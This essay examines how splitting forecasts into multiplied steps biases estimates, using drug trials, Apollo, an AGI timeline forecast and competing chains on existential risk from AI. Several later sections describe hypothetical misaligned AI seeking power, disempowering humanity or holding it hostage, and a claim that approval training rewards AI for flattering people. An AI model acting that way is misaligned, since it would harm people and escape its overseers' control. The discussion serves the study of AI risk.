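Psychologists have studied how dividing an event into parts changes the probability people give it. Their best-known experiments concern lists of alternatives, any one of which would be enough to cause the event. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each one caused the failure. Some diagrams left out several branches. People who saw those should have added the missing causes' share to the branch for all other problems, but they hardly noticed the omissions.

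Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. They attributed 44 percent of failures to something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine when the diagram named other causes, such as the starting and ignition systems, but 22 percent when it did not. *Fault Trees* also reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, but that adding detail within the branches had only small effects.

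Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by assuming that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73 percent. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, depends on how much support each has in the person's mind:

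judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Naming the parts of a hypothesis, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support. Suppose a plan's success and failure have equal support, so people judge success to be 50 percent likely. If listing ten ways to fail doubles the support for failure, the judged chance of success drops to 33 percent, even before anyone multiplies the odds of the steps together.

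Findings about alternatives can apply to lists of requirements. A car starts only if the battery, the fuel system and the ignition all work, so a list of its possible faults is also a list of requirements for starting. However, Fischhoff and colleagues asked only about cars that had already failed to start, and Tversky and Koehler's students were dividing deaths among causes. Nobody in these experiments had to estimate the probability of a late step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The results suggest that a long list of requirements makes failure seem more likely, but they do not test Yudkowsky's claim about conditional probabilities.

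Unpacking can also make an optimist's conclusion seem more likely. The political scientist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for a country's future, and found that imagining many possibilities in detail can make too many of them seem likely. According to CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, open-minded experts forecast better overall, but risked giving alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Someone who imagines many ways to avert a catastrophe could similarly overestimate the chance that they would work.

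People's estimates for the parts do not always add up to more than the whole. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them will add up to exactly 100 percent. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the estimates added up to more than the whole in some cases and less in others.

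### Whether multiplying improves estimates

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested estimation by multiplication, though for quantities rather than the probabilities of events. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. Some people guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated components that multiply to give the answer. The table shows six of the ten quantities. An error of 10 means that the typical answer was ten times too high or too low.

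| Quantity | Error of direct guesses | Error after multiplying components |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the United States per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of American presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States per year | 4.9 | 47 |

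Multiplying gave better answers for five of the six quantities above three million, and worse answers for three of the four smaller ones. An earlier experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed shows the same pattern. For six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, multiplying reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to 3. For five more familiar quantities, it increased the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

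The result was worst for Argentine immigrants, plausibly because splitting that question did not make it any easier. People disagreed as much about each component as about the total. Splitting a political forecast into steps can fail for the same reason. A forecaster who cannot say how likely a treaty is may find it just as hard to say how likely China is to sign once the United States has signed.

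MacGregor and Armstrong warn that errors in the same direction can be "explosive". *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* likewise describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors. A forecaster who underestimates the odds of one late step because they learned too little from imagining that earlier steps succeeded will probably underestimate the odds of the other late steps for the same reason.

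Practice and instruction may reduce such errors. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. But the training was a general course in avoiding errors of judgment, so the gain does not show whether breaking a question into steps helps.

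One part of MacGregor and Armstrong's reasoning supports the doubter. They expected people's direct guesses at very small numbers to be too high, just as guesses at very large ones tend to be too low. If prevention has one chance in a million, someone guessing directly might well say 5 percent, and working through the steps could lower that estimate. But their experiments included no tiny probabilities, and a forecaster has to choose a method before knowing whether the right answer is tiny.

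## Forecasts and records in which step odds were multiplied

Drug companies routinely multiply step odds, which they can take from thousands of finished cases. A new drug normally has to pass three phases of trials in people and then a regulator's review. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a much larger group. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023.

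| Stage | Success rate among drugs that reached it | Drugs left out of 1,000 that started |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

The four rates multiply to 6.7 percent, the same overall approval rate that Norstella reports. The match is weak evidence for the figure, because analysts usually calculate the overall rate by multiplying the stage rates. The better reason to trust it is that each stage rate is a count among drugs that had already passed the previous stage. Multiplying each drug's chances as they stood at the start (47 percent of passing Phase I, 13 percent of passing Phase II, and so on) would give 0.03 percent, more than 200 times too low.

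Multiplication also works here because nearly all the stages are necessary. Regulators sometimes approve a drug for a deadly disease before Phase III is finished, but a company usually can't get a drug to market by skipping a stage.

According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the data cover 10,954 development programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease. A drug tested against three diseases therefore counts three times. It can fail twice and still reach the market, so the chance that a drug wins approval for at least one disease must be higher than 6.7 percent.

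The rates for the four stages also come from different drugs, since a drug that a regulator reviewed in 2014 had entered Phase I years earlier. This matters when the rates are changing. Norstella reports that more than 75 percent of drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08 but fewer than 40 percent do now. If companies are dropping weak drugs sooner, the survivors should do better in later phases, though so far the Phase II and III rates have fallen too. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, consider phase-to-phase rates biased and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved.

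These problems produce fairly small errors. An earlier report by BIO, the trade association of American biotechnology companies, put the overall success rate at 9.6 percent, or 11.9 percent without cancer drugs. The next study covered 9,704 programmes, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. In Vivo reports that the rate was 7.9 percent three years before the latest study. A company that still relied on the 9.6 percent figure would be too optimistic by a factor of about 1.4.

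### The 5 percent Moon landing

According to a story often told about the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that astronauts had less than a 5 percent chance of landing on the Moon and returning safely. The best source is Trudy Bell and Karl Esch's 1989 article on the space shuttle in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Haggai Cohen, a senior NASA engineer in the Apollo years, told them that NASA had hired General Electric to make a full numerical estimate. He said the agency's administrator stopped the work because he thought the numbers would do irreparable harm if they became public.

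The story therefore depends on one official's memory of events more than two decades earlier. Cohen was in a good position to know, but he doesn't list the components or their failure rates, or say whether the 5 percent was for one flight or the whole programme. His account is decent evidence that someone produced a very pessimistic figure, but we can't learn much from it about how they reached that figure.

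NASA attempted seven Moon landings between 1969 and 1972. Six succeeded, and Apollo 13 had to turn back, but every crew came home. If each flight had had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. But the flights used nearly the same hardware, so their outcomes were not independent. If the 5 percent was for the programme as a whole, its success is much weaker evidence against the estimate, because even a forecast of certain success would have given that outcome only 20 times the probability.

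An invented example shows how careful engineers could arrive at such a number. Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each independently works 99.7 percent of the time. The chance that all work is just under 5 percent. If the true rate for each part is 99.9 percent, the chance is 37 percent. With only a few hundred tests of parts in total, engineers could hardly tell those two rates apart, so the final figure would be very uncertain even if the design never changed.

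Apollo's design changed after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967. Engineers redesigned the hatch so that a crew could open it quickly, and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin. By NASA's account, the agency launched Apollo 4 without a crew that November to show that the Saturn V rocket could do what the mission required. A test like that gives engineers a chance to find faults before anyone's life depends on the rocket, though the rocket becomes safer only if they fix them. In the invented spacecraft, cutting each part's failure rate to a tenth raises the chance of success from 5 to 74 percent.

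Backup parts help too. If the invented spacecraft carried two of every part and the two always failed independently, its chance of success would rise from 5 to 99 percent. If a tenth of failures disabled both copies at once, as with pumps in a reactor, the chance would be about 74 percent. Some real parts had no backup, such as the lunar module's engine for leaving the Moon, which its designers therefore kept simple. Other equipment turned out to have a second use. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. A calculation that required the main spacecraft to keep working all the way to the Moon and back would have implied that they died.

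General Electric's figure could therefore have been right for the craft as it was then designed and still have been a bad forecast of what NASA would achieve. It might have been most useful for showing which parts needed work. Cohen said that NASA avoided numerical risk estimates afterwards. Avoiding them did not improve its later judgments. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

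### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the same arithmetic, but with no record of failure rates to draw on. They put the chance of "transformative" artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 0.4 percent. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and uses the contest's definition of transformative AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this definition is demanding, since it excludes AI that is better than people at everything but costs more, as well as cheap AI that is excellent at some jobs and useless at others.

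| Step, given the steps above | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| AI that can replace a worker costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay the result past 2043 | 70% |
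| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not | 95% |

The odds of completing the five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent, and the odds of avoiding the five possible delays multiply to 38 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41 percent when they apply the same method to the year 2100, so the method does not always give a tiny answer, and much of the pessimism comes from the deadline.

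They also tried to avoid the worst mistake in the calculation about ten governments. Ted Sanders told critics in the paper's discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that the figures assume the earlier steps have succeeded, and that some would otherwise be far lower. For example, the 46 percent for chips and electricity is the chance in a world that already has the algorithms, the low running costs and the robots.

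A critic whom Sanders calls Paul replied that conditional probabilities do not help if the steps aren't required. He compared the forecast to a sum of five random quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. If the quantities are independent, the conditional probability for each is still one half, so multiplying them gives 1 in 32 even when only the sum matters.

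Paul thought AI worked like the sum. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could manage with today's robots, while a weaker one would need far better machines. He also pointed out that the third step, taken literally, already implies the conclusion. If AI that can replace a worker costs less than $25 an hour, most of the definition has already been met.

Sanders answered that today's robots could not do most human jobs even with a human-level mind in control. He wrote that plenty of people around the world would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company employs them. That is good evidence that robots are an obstacle under such a strict definition. It doesn't show how much robots must improve, because that depends on the AI controlling them. A single fixed requirement for robots will therefore rule out some combinations of robots and AI that would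 have worked.

The third step lowers the result more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on how much computation the human brain performs, and concluded that a given amount of computing would have to become at least 100,000 times cheaper. Paul objected that computers already match people on many visual tasks with millions of times less computation than that approach would suggest. He later withdrew part of this criticism, because the paper does consider algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but he still thought the estimate was badly off. Raising the step's probability from 16 to 80 percent would raise the overall forecast to 2 percent.

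### Delays without accelerations

Each of the last five steps can only lower the forecast. Another commenter proposed adding events that could speed up progress as much as the listed ones could slow it down, such as an international race like the one to the Moon, an economic boom that pours money into AI, or an expensive superintelligent AI that makes the missing discoveries. If each has a 5 percent chance of making AGI achievable by the deadline again, the combined chance is more than 14 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the combined chance is still about 3 percent.

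The commenter admitted that these chances may be too high given the paper's own assumptions. If the technical steps are as hard as the first five figures imply, the project misses the deadline by decades in most scenarios, and making up decades is much harder than delaying a project that is barely on time. Sanders still called it "very reasonable" to include such events, and agreed that including them would make the result much higher.

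Sanders also accepted a criticism of the 70 percent for wars. Much of the danger in that step comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But the previous steps assume that chip production has grown massively, probably in many countries, which would make Taiwan less important. Sanders wrote that perhaps he and his co-author had been "too anchored to today's distribution of production". Yudkowsky suspected the same error in Silver's six stages, and here a forecaster conceded that he may have made it. However, raising the figure for wars to 95 percent moves the forecast only from 0.4 to 0.54 percent, and removing all five possible delays moves it only to 1.1 percent.

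Another objection was that if the technical steps are as unlikely as forecast, any success by 2043 would probably come only just in time, leaving few years for a war or depression to interfere. Sanders replied that such events would cause delays before the steps were completed. He multiplies the chance that AGI would arrive on time if nothing derailed it by the chance that nothing does. That reading is consistent, but readers of the table could easily think that the ten events happen in order.

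Sanders thought that uncertainty about the steps justified the low total, and that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who claim to be very sure. He has a point if every step is necessary, since an overall probability of 10 percent would require an average of about 79 percent per step. But 0.4 percent is also a confident forecast, because it means being 99.6 percent certain that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043, and someone who is unsure whether the list of steps is right cannot be that certain.

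### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence mostly concerns the first two steps. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid development.

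These are forecasts by people who already expected fast progress, and an automated coder is a much lower bar than AI that can do nearly every job. The later update also assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are not evidence about regulation, wars or the other delays. Coding may also be a poor guide to the second step. An AI can test a program within seconds, but Sanders doubted that one could learn to teach children to swim by trial and error on that scale. He also mentioned self-driving cars, which learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in parts of several American cities, which weakens that example, though they took many years and a great deal of real driving to develop.

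If the first two steps were already certain and the other eight figures stayed the same, the forecast would rise only to 1.7 percent. The real disagreement is about whether those eight figures should stay the same. Sanders suggested in the forum thread that he and Paul differed mainly on how quickly AI would improve itself, and Paul agreed. If AI systems take over most AI research, they could lower running costs and help design robots and chip factories, so most of the technical steps would share a cause. If they mainly speed up software, factories and power plants will still take years to build. Progress in coding is evidence about whether AI could begin to take over AI research, but it can't show how fast factories would follow.

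The forecast will probably remain unresolved for years. If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, that will hardly help to choose between the estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent, since that outcome is very likely under both.

### Counted odds and estimated odds

All three calculations can be arithmetically correct, but the drug figures are more reliable because analysts got them by counting actual outcomes. Nobody has comparable counts of how often civilisations that invent the algorithms for AGI go on to build cheap robots.

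Failure counts alone would not have been enough to forecast Apollo's success, because engineers can count how often a valve fails and still not know how often its replacement will. Drug success rates are better in this respect because they already include the results of companies' efforts to fix problems, such as changing doses, choosing different patients and running a second trial when the first has poor results. An estimate based on a fixed design leaves out the repairs people will make once they see the design failing.

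The doubtful forecasts also depend much more than the drug records do on what the forecaster chooses to list. The overall rate for drugs fell by about a third between BIO's report and the latest study, while adding three possible accelerations at 5 percent each multiplies the AGI forecast by more than thirty.

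## Opposite chains about whether humanity survives advanced AI

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how advanced AI will turn out. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, the forecaster lists six things that would all have to go wrong, gives each a 50 percent chance, and multiplies to get 1.6 percent. The same method gives a 1.6 percent chance of survival if the forecaster instead lists six things that would all have to go right. The two estimates should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to about 3 percent.

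The forecaster went from near-certain survival to near-certain catastrophe without learning anything new, just by dividing a different outcome into steps. Published estimates of the risk from AI differ almost as widely, and some of the people who made them have argued about whether the choice of which outcome to divide is the reason.

### Six premises for catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He calls a system misaligned if flaws in its goals would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. He had in mind systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy.

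| Premise, given those above | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
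| This destroys humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) | 95% |

The product is 5.1 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for example if someone builds such a system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

He asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He gives two reasons 5 percent might be too high: he suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it. He also mentions the usual faults of long chains, which are reasons to think 5 percent is too low, but adds that a short argument can hide conditions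 that a long one states.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises: such AI is feasible (65 percent), aligned systems are much harder to build (35 percent), and misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent. If the original answer had come from a habit of choosing middling figures, halving the number of premises should have raised it considerably. But the check is weak, because he tried to keep the two sets of figures consistent and had become used to thinking in six premises. The shorter version should also be at least as probable as the longer one, since every case that satisfies the six premises satisfies the three, yet it came out half a percentage point lower. That difference hardly matters with numbers this rough, but it is the same kind of error as judging that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than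 a bank teller.

### What has to go right

The list that Soares posted as So8res in July 2022 gives about fifteen conditions for humanity to survive advanced AI, in three groups. Some concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use advanced AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with it, a leading organisation must know of this plan and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Others concern research. People working on alignment must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced system to study. The rest concern the organisation that builds the system, which must tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, notice warning signs, and keep its discoveries from leaking or leaving with a breakaway group.

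Soares gives no probabilities for the items. If someone gave each of fifteen items an 80 percent chance, assuming success in the others, the product would be 3.5 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 46 percent. His estimate that ruin is more than 90 percent likely therefore doesn't follow from the length of the list.

A reader called titotal pointed out that the list also omits an assumption Soares makes, that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, failing at one of the items would not necessarily mean ruin. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption. He argued that human ability in science is an accidental by-product of evolution, so machines could be far better at it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger calls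 this a strong hint, not a proof. Go has fixed rules and the program could play millions of games, whereas an AI could hardly practise taking over the world that way. The list supports a high estimate of ruin only if most of the failures on it would be fatal, which requires a separate argument.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also wants to start from success. He compares the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position they can probably win from. For AI, that would be a lasting situation in which nobody releases a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's wording leads readers to picture one system or a few, although many companies and governments may build them. If each of 20 systems independently has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. The real figure could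 be much lower because the systems would probably share designs and safeguards, but a reader who pictures one system would overlook how the risk grows with the number of systems.

Carlsmith replied that an estimate of the chance of reaching a near-ideal future would have to cover too many other things, including people who misuse well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could have said more clearly that such a state is necessary. Lifland accepted that the wider question was harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

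### The argument over method

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent came mostly from giving the steps middling probabilities. At 50 percent per step, six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, and Carlsmith's answer is close to the geometric mean of the two. This gives the worry some support, but the match could be a coincidence, since Carlsmith's figures range from 40 to 95 percent and he gives reasons for each.

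Soares tested the effect of a longer list on himself, which was a rough attempt by one person but a cleaner test than comparing different people. His quick figures for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower answer, and his figures of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent multiplied to 69 percent. On his figures, the two versions describe practically the same event, because he was certain of the incentives and certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and nothing could disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage. The longer list still lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the effect. The result also suggests that the effect is too small to explain the gap between 77 and 5 percent.

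Carlsmith also checked the argument by rewording it as a list of ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe, and got a 95 percent chance of survival. Soares objected that this is the same calculation. Any one of the ways is enough, so a cautious person who gives each of six ways a 50 percent chance will get 98.4 percent. He wanted a chain in which survival, too, requires several things at once. In his example, to be alive in 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take that problem seriously and handle it competently. With chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, survival is only 22.5 percent likely. Soares says the numbers are not his own. He thought the difficult and useful task was to reconcile a chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival.

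Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three, since it might survive even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy version of the problem. He also thought that arguments differ in how many separate things they depend on. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, for example, requires several unrelated events however anyone describes it. He thought his own premises were mostly necessary too, since nearly any story in which AI disempowers humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage along the way. He therefore doubted that most of the risk lay in cases his premises left out. Soares agreed that some arguments depend on many things at once and others don't, but he thought survival was the outcome that required many things.

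Carlsmith also suggested that when the steps share a common cause, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner carried him through every stage, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he had it, while still allowing for a win without it. For AI, the possible common causes he proposed were a very rapid increase in capabilities, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about the subject as a whole. He doubted that the difficulty of alignment had much to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds, so the main link between those steps might be that the same people turn out to be right about all of them.

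This suggestion improves consistency more than Carlsmith claims. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that society handles AI incompetently, and that catastrophe is 60 percent likely if it does and 5 percent likely if it doesn't. The chance of catastrophe is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 18.75 percent. The chance of survival is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.95, or 81.25 percent. These add up to 100 percent without any adjustment because the forecaster has sorted all possible futures into two groups and estimated both outcomes in each. A list of steps toward one outcome covers a single group of futures and gives little information about the rest.

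The two men also disagreed about whether early damage from AI would lead governments to act. Soares, who had little faith in warnings after COVID-19, predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He also thought there might be no warning, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly convincing, but noted that people had reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could easily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. But he considered raising the probability of his fifth premise, since an AI that had done a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further.

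### The superforecasters' three answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to assess the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their final answers, from May 2023, with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters (median) |
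|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 30% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people would build such AI and find it hard to align. Their figures for those three premises multiply to 42 percent, and his multiply to 21 percent. But they thought catastrophe was far less likely to follow, with their last three figures multiplying to 0.5 percent and his to 25 percent. The main disagreement is therefore about whether people would contain the damage, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that advanced AI is coming soon. Raising Carlsmith's first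 premise to 100 percent increases the product of all his figures to only 7.9 percent.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument, their median was 1 percent, about five times the product of their median answers. Medians can produce such a gap even if each person's overall estimate equals the product of their own steps, so the gap doesn't prove the multiple-stage fallacy, that the steps had made them too optimistic. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One says 10 and 90 percent, another 90 and 10, and the last 10 and 10. Their own products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9 percent. But the median answer for each step is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent.

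The gap was in the opposite direction in September 2022, when 21 superforecasters answered separately before working as a team. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.9 percent, but their median overall figure was 0.3 percent. At least a dozen gave an overall figure that matches the product of their own six answers, so their overall figures are not an independent check. A few gave overall figures that differ from their products. One gave 5 percent when the product was 0.007 percent, and another gave 15 percent when the product was 0.4 percent. They may have distrusted the multiplication or counted catastrophes that the premises leave out.

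The superforecasters' answers to two other questions imply a higher figure, 2.4 percent. They gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6 percent chance that, if it arrived by then, people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe by 2200. This figure covers 130 more years than Carlsmith's version and includes any loss of control, whether or not it satisfies his premises, but it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. It also concerns a different technology, since AGI's 40 percent chance of existing by 2070 compares with an 80 percent chance that Carlsmith's kind of AI would be feasible.

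The answers of 0.2, 1 and 2.4 percent therefore do not all measure the same risk, so their differences cannot show how much the chain biased anyone. The lowest answer also depends partly on an ethical judgment. Superforecasters gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which depends partly on how good a future run by AI would be. Replacing that 40 percent with Carlsmith's 95 percent raises the product of their estimates from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

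Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters. He did not find their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. The people he asked to review the report disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002 percent, after giving the alignment premise 0.1 percent and disempowerment 0.5 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65 percent. He gave every premise at least 75 percent. His six figures multiply to 44 percent, so a chain of six steps need not produce a low probability.

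### Five ways to avoid disaster

The same dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published a long reply.

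| What could save humanity, if those above fail | Chance it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to make it safe | 70% |
| Researchers find better ways to make it safe | 70% |
| People notice dangerous near-misses and shut it down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that an insane risk and wants the world to do much more about it. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and answered that each of his figures already assumed failure at the earlier stages, and that even if training failed and no warning came, it was far from certain that everyone would die. In Trump's campaign, by contrast, he thought a candidate who got through the first three stages would very probably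 get through the others.

Harms replied that calling a figure conditional does not make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had supported his uncertainty by taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms applied the same method to the steps required for survival. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 may think 99 percent is a sensible estimate of the chance of surviving that year. Multiplying a hundred such estimates gives a 37 percent chance of survival, and therefore a 63 percent chance of extinction.

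The example is deliberately silly, but it gives Bentham's Bulldog a way to check his estimate. A 97.4 percent chance of survival over the same century requires yearly chances that average about 99.97 percent. He may well defend that figure, since a civilisation that had lived safely with such AI until 2092 would have good reason to expect to survive 2093. A forecaster who finds 99.97 percent too confident for a single year should also find a 2.6 percent risk of extinction too low for the century.

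Harms also complained that the five stages leave out other disasters. People might use an obedient AI to kill everyone, and Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from misuse at 8 percent. If that figure refers to equally serious outcomes and doesn't overlap with the 2.6 percent, the total is 10.6 percent. A single rogue system might also hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were safe, or people might gradually give up control to keep up with competitors.

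The two 70 percent estimates for alignment are another weakness. Harms doubts that training on human approval can make AI safe, because it rewards an AI for saying what people like to hear, and he thinks today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. If he is right, ordinary training will fail for reasons that also make better methods harder to find. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 40 percent chance that it is hard. Suppose also that each approach has a 95 percent chance of working if alignment is easy and a 32.5 percent chance if it is hard, so each has a 70 percent chance overall. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and better methods have a 39 percent chance of working. Replacing the second 70 percent with 39 percent doubles the risk to 5.3 percent. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that he had already lowered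 his estimate for better methods to 70 percent to account for this, but he would then have to explain why he is so confident in them.

A list of ways to survive can support either optimism or pessimism, depending on how likely each one is. Humanity might survive because a scientific obstacle stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, because people ban the research, because powerful AI has no goals that lead it to destroy humanity, or because people can reliably detect and disable any system with such goals. If each of these has a 50 percent chance if the ones before it have failed, catastrophe is 6.3 percent likely. At 20 percent each it is 41 percent likely, and at 10 percent each it is 66 percent likely. Forecasters who give each one a modest chance can therefore reach an estimate close to Soares's or to Carlsmith's, depending on whether they consider 10 percent or 50 percent modest.

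### Making the two sides add up

A forecaster can test a chain by writing one for the opposite outcome and then accounting for every case that neither chain covers:

P(catastrophe by the listed steps) + P(catastrophe some other way) + P(survival by the listed steps) + P(survival some other way) = 100%

The unsure forecaster with six steps on each side gives 1.6 percent to each chain, leaving the other 96.9 percent unassigned. Neither product is an estimate of the outcome until the forecaster divides that remainder between the two outcomes.

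The test also shows where two people disagree. Carlsmith's original figures, with his extra percentage point or two, imply about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, while Soares's three-premise figures imply 77 percent. Suppose both accepted Soares's illustrative 22.5 percent for his three survival conditions and agreed that humanity would survive if all three held.

| | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
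| Catastrophe | 7% | 77% |
| Survival with all three conditions | 22.5% | 22.5% |
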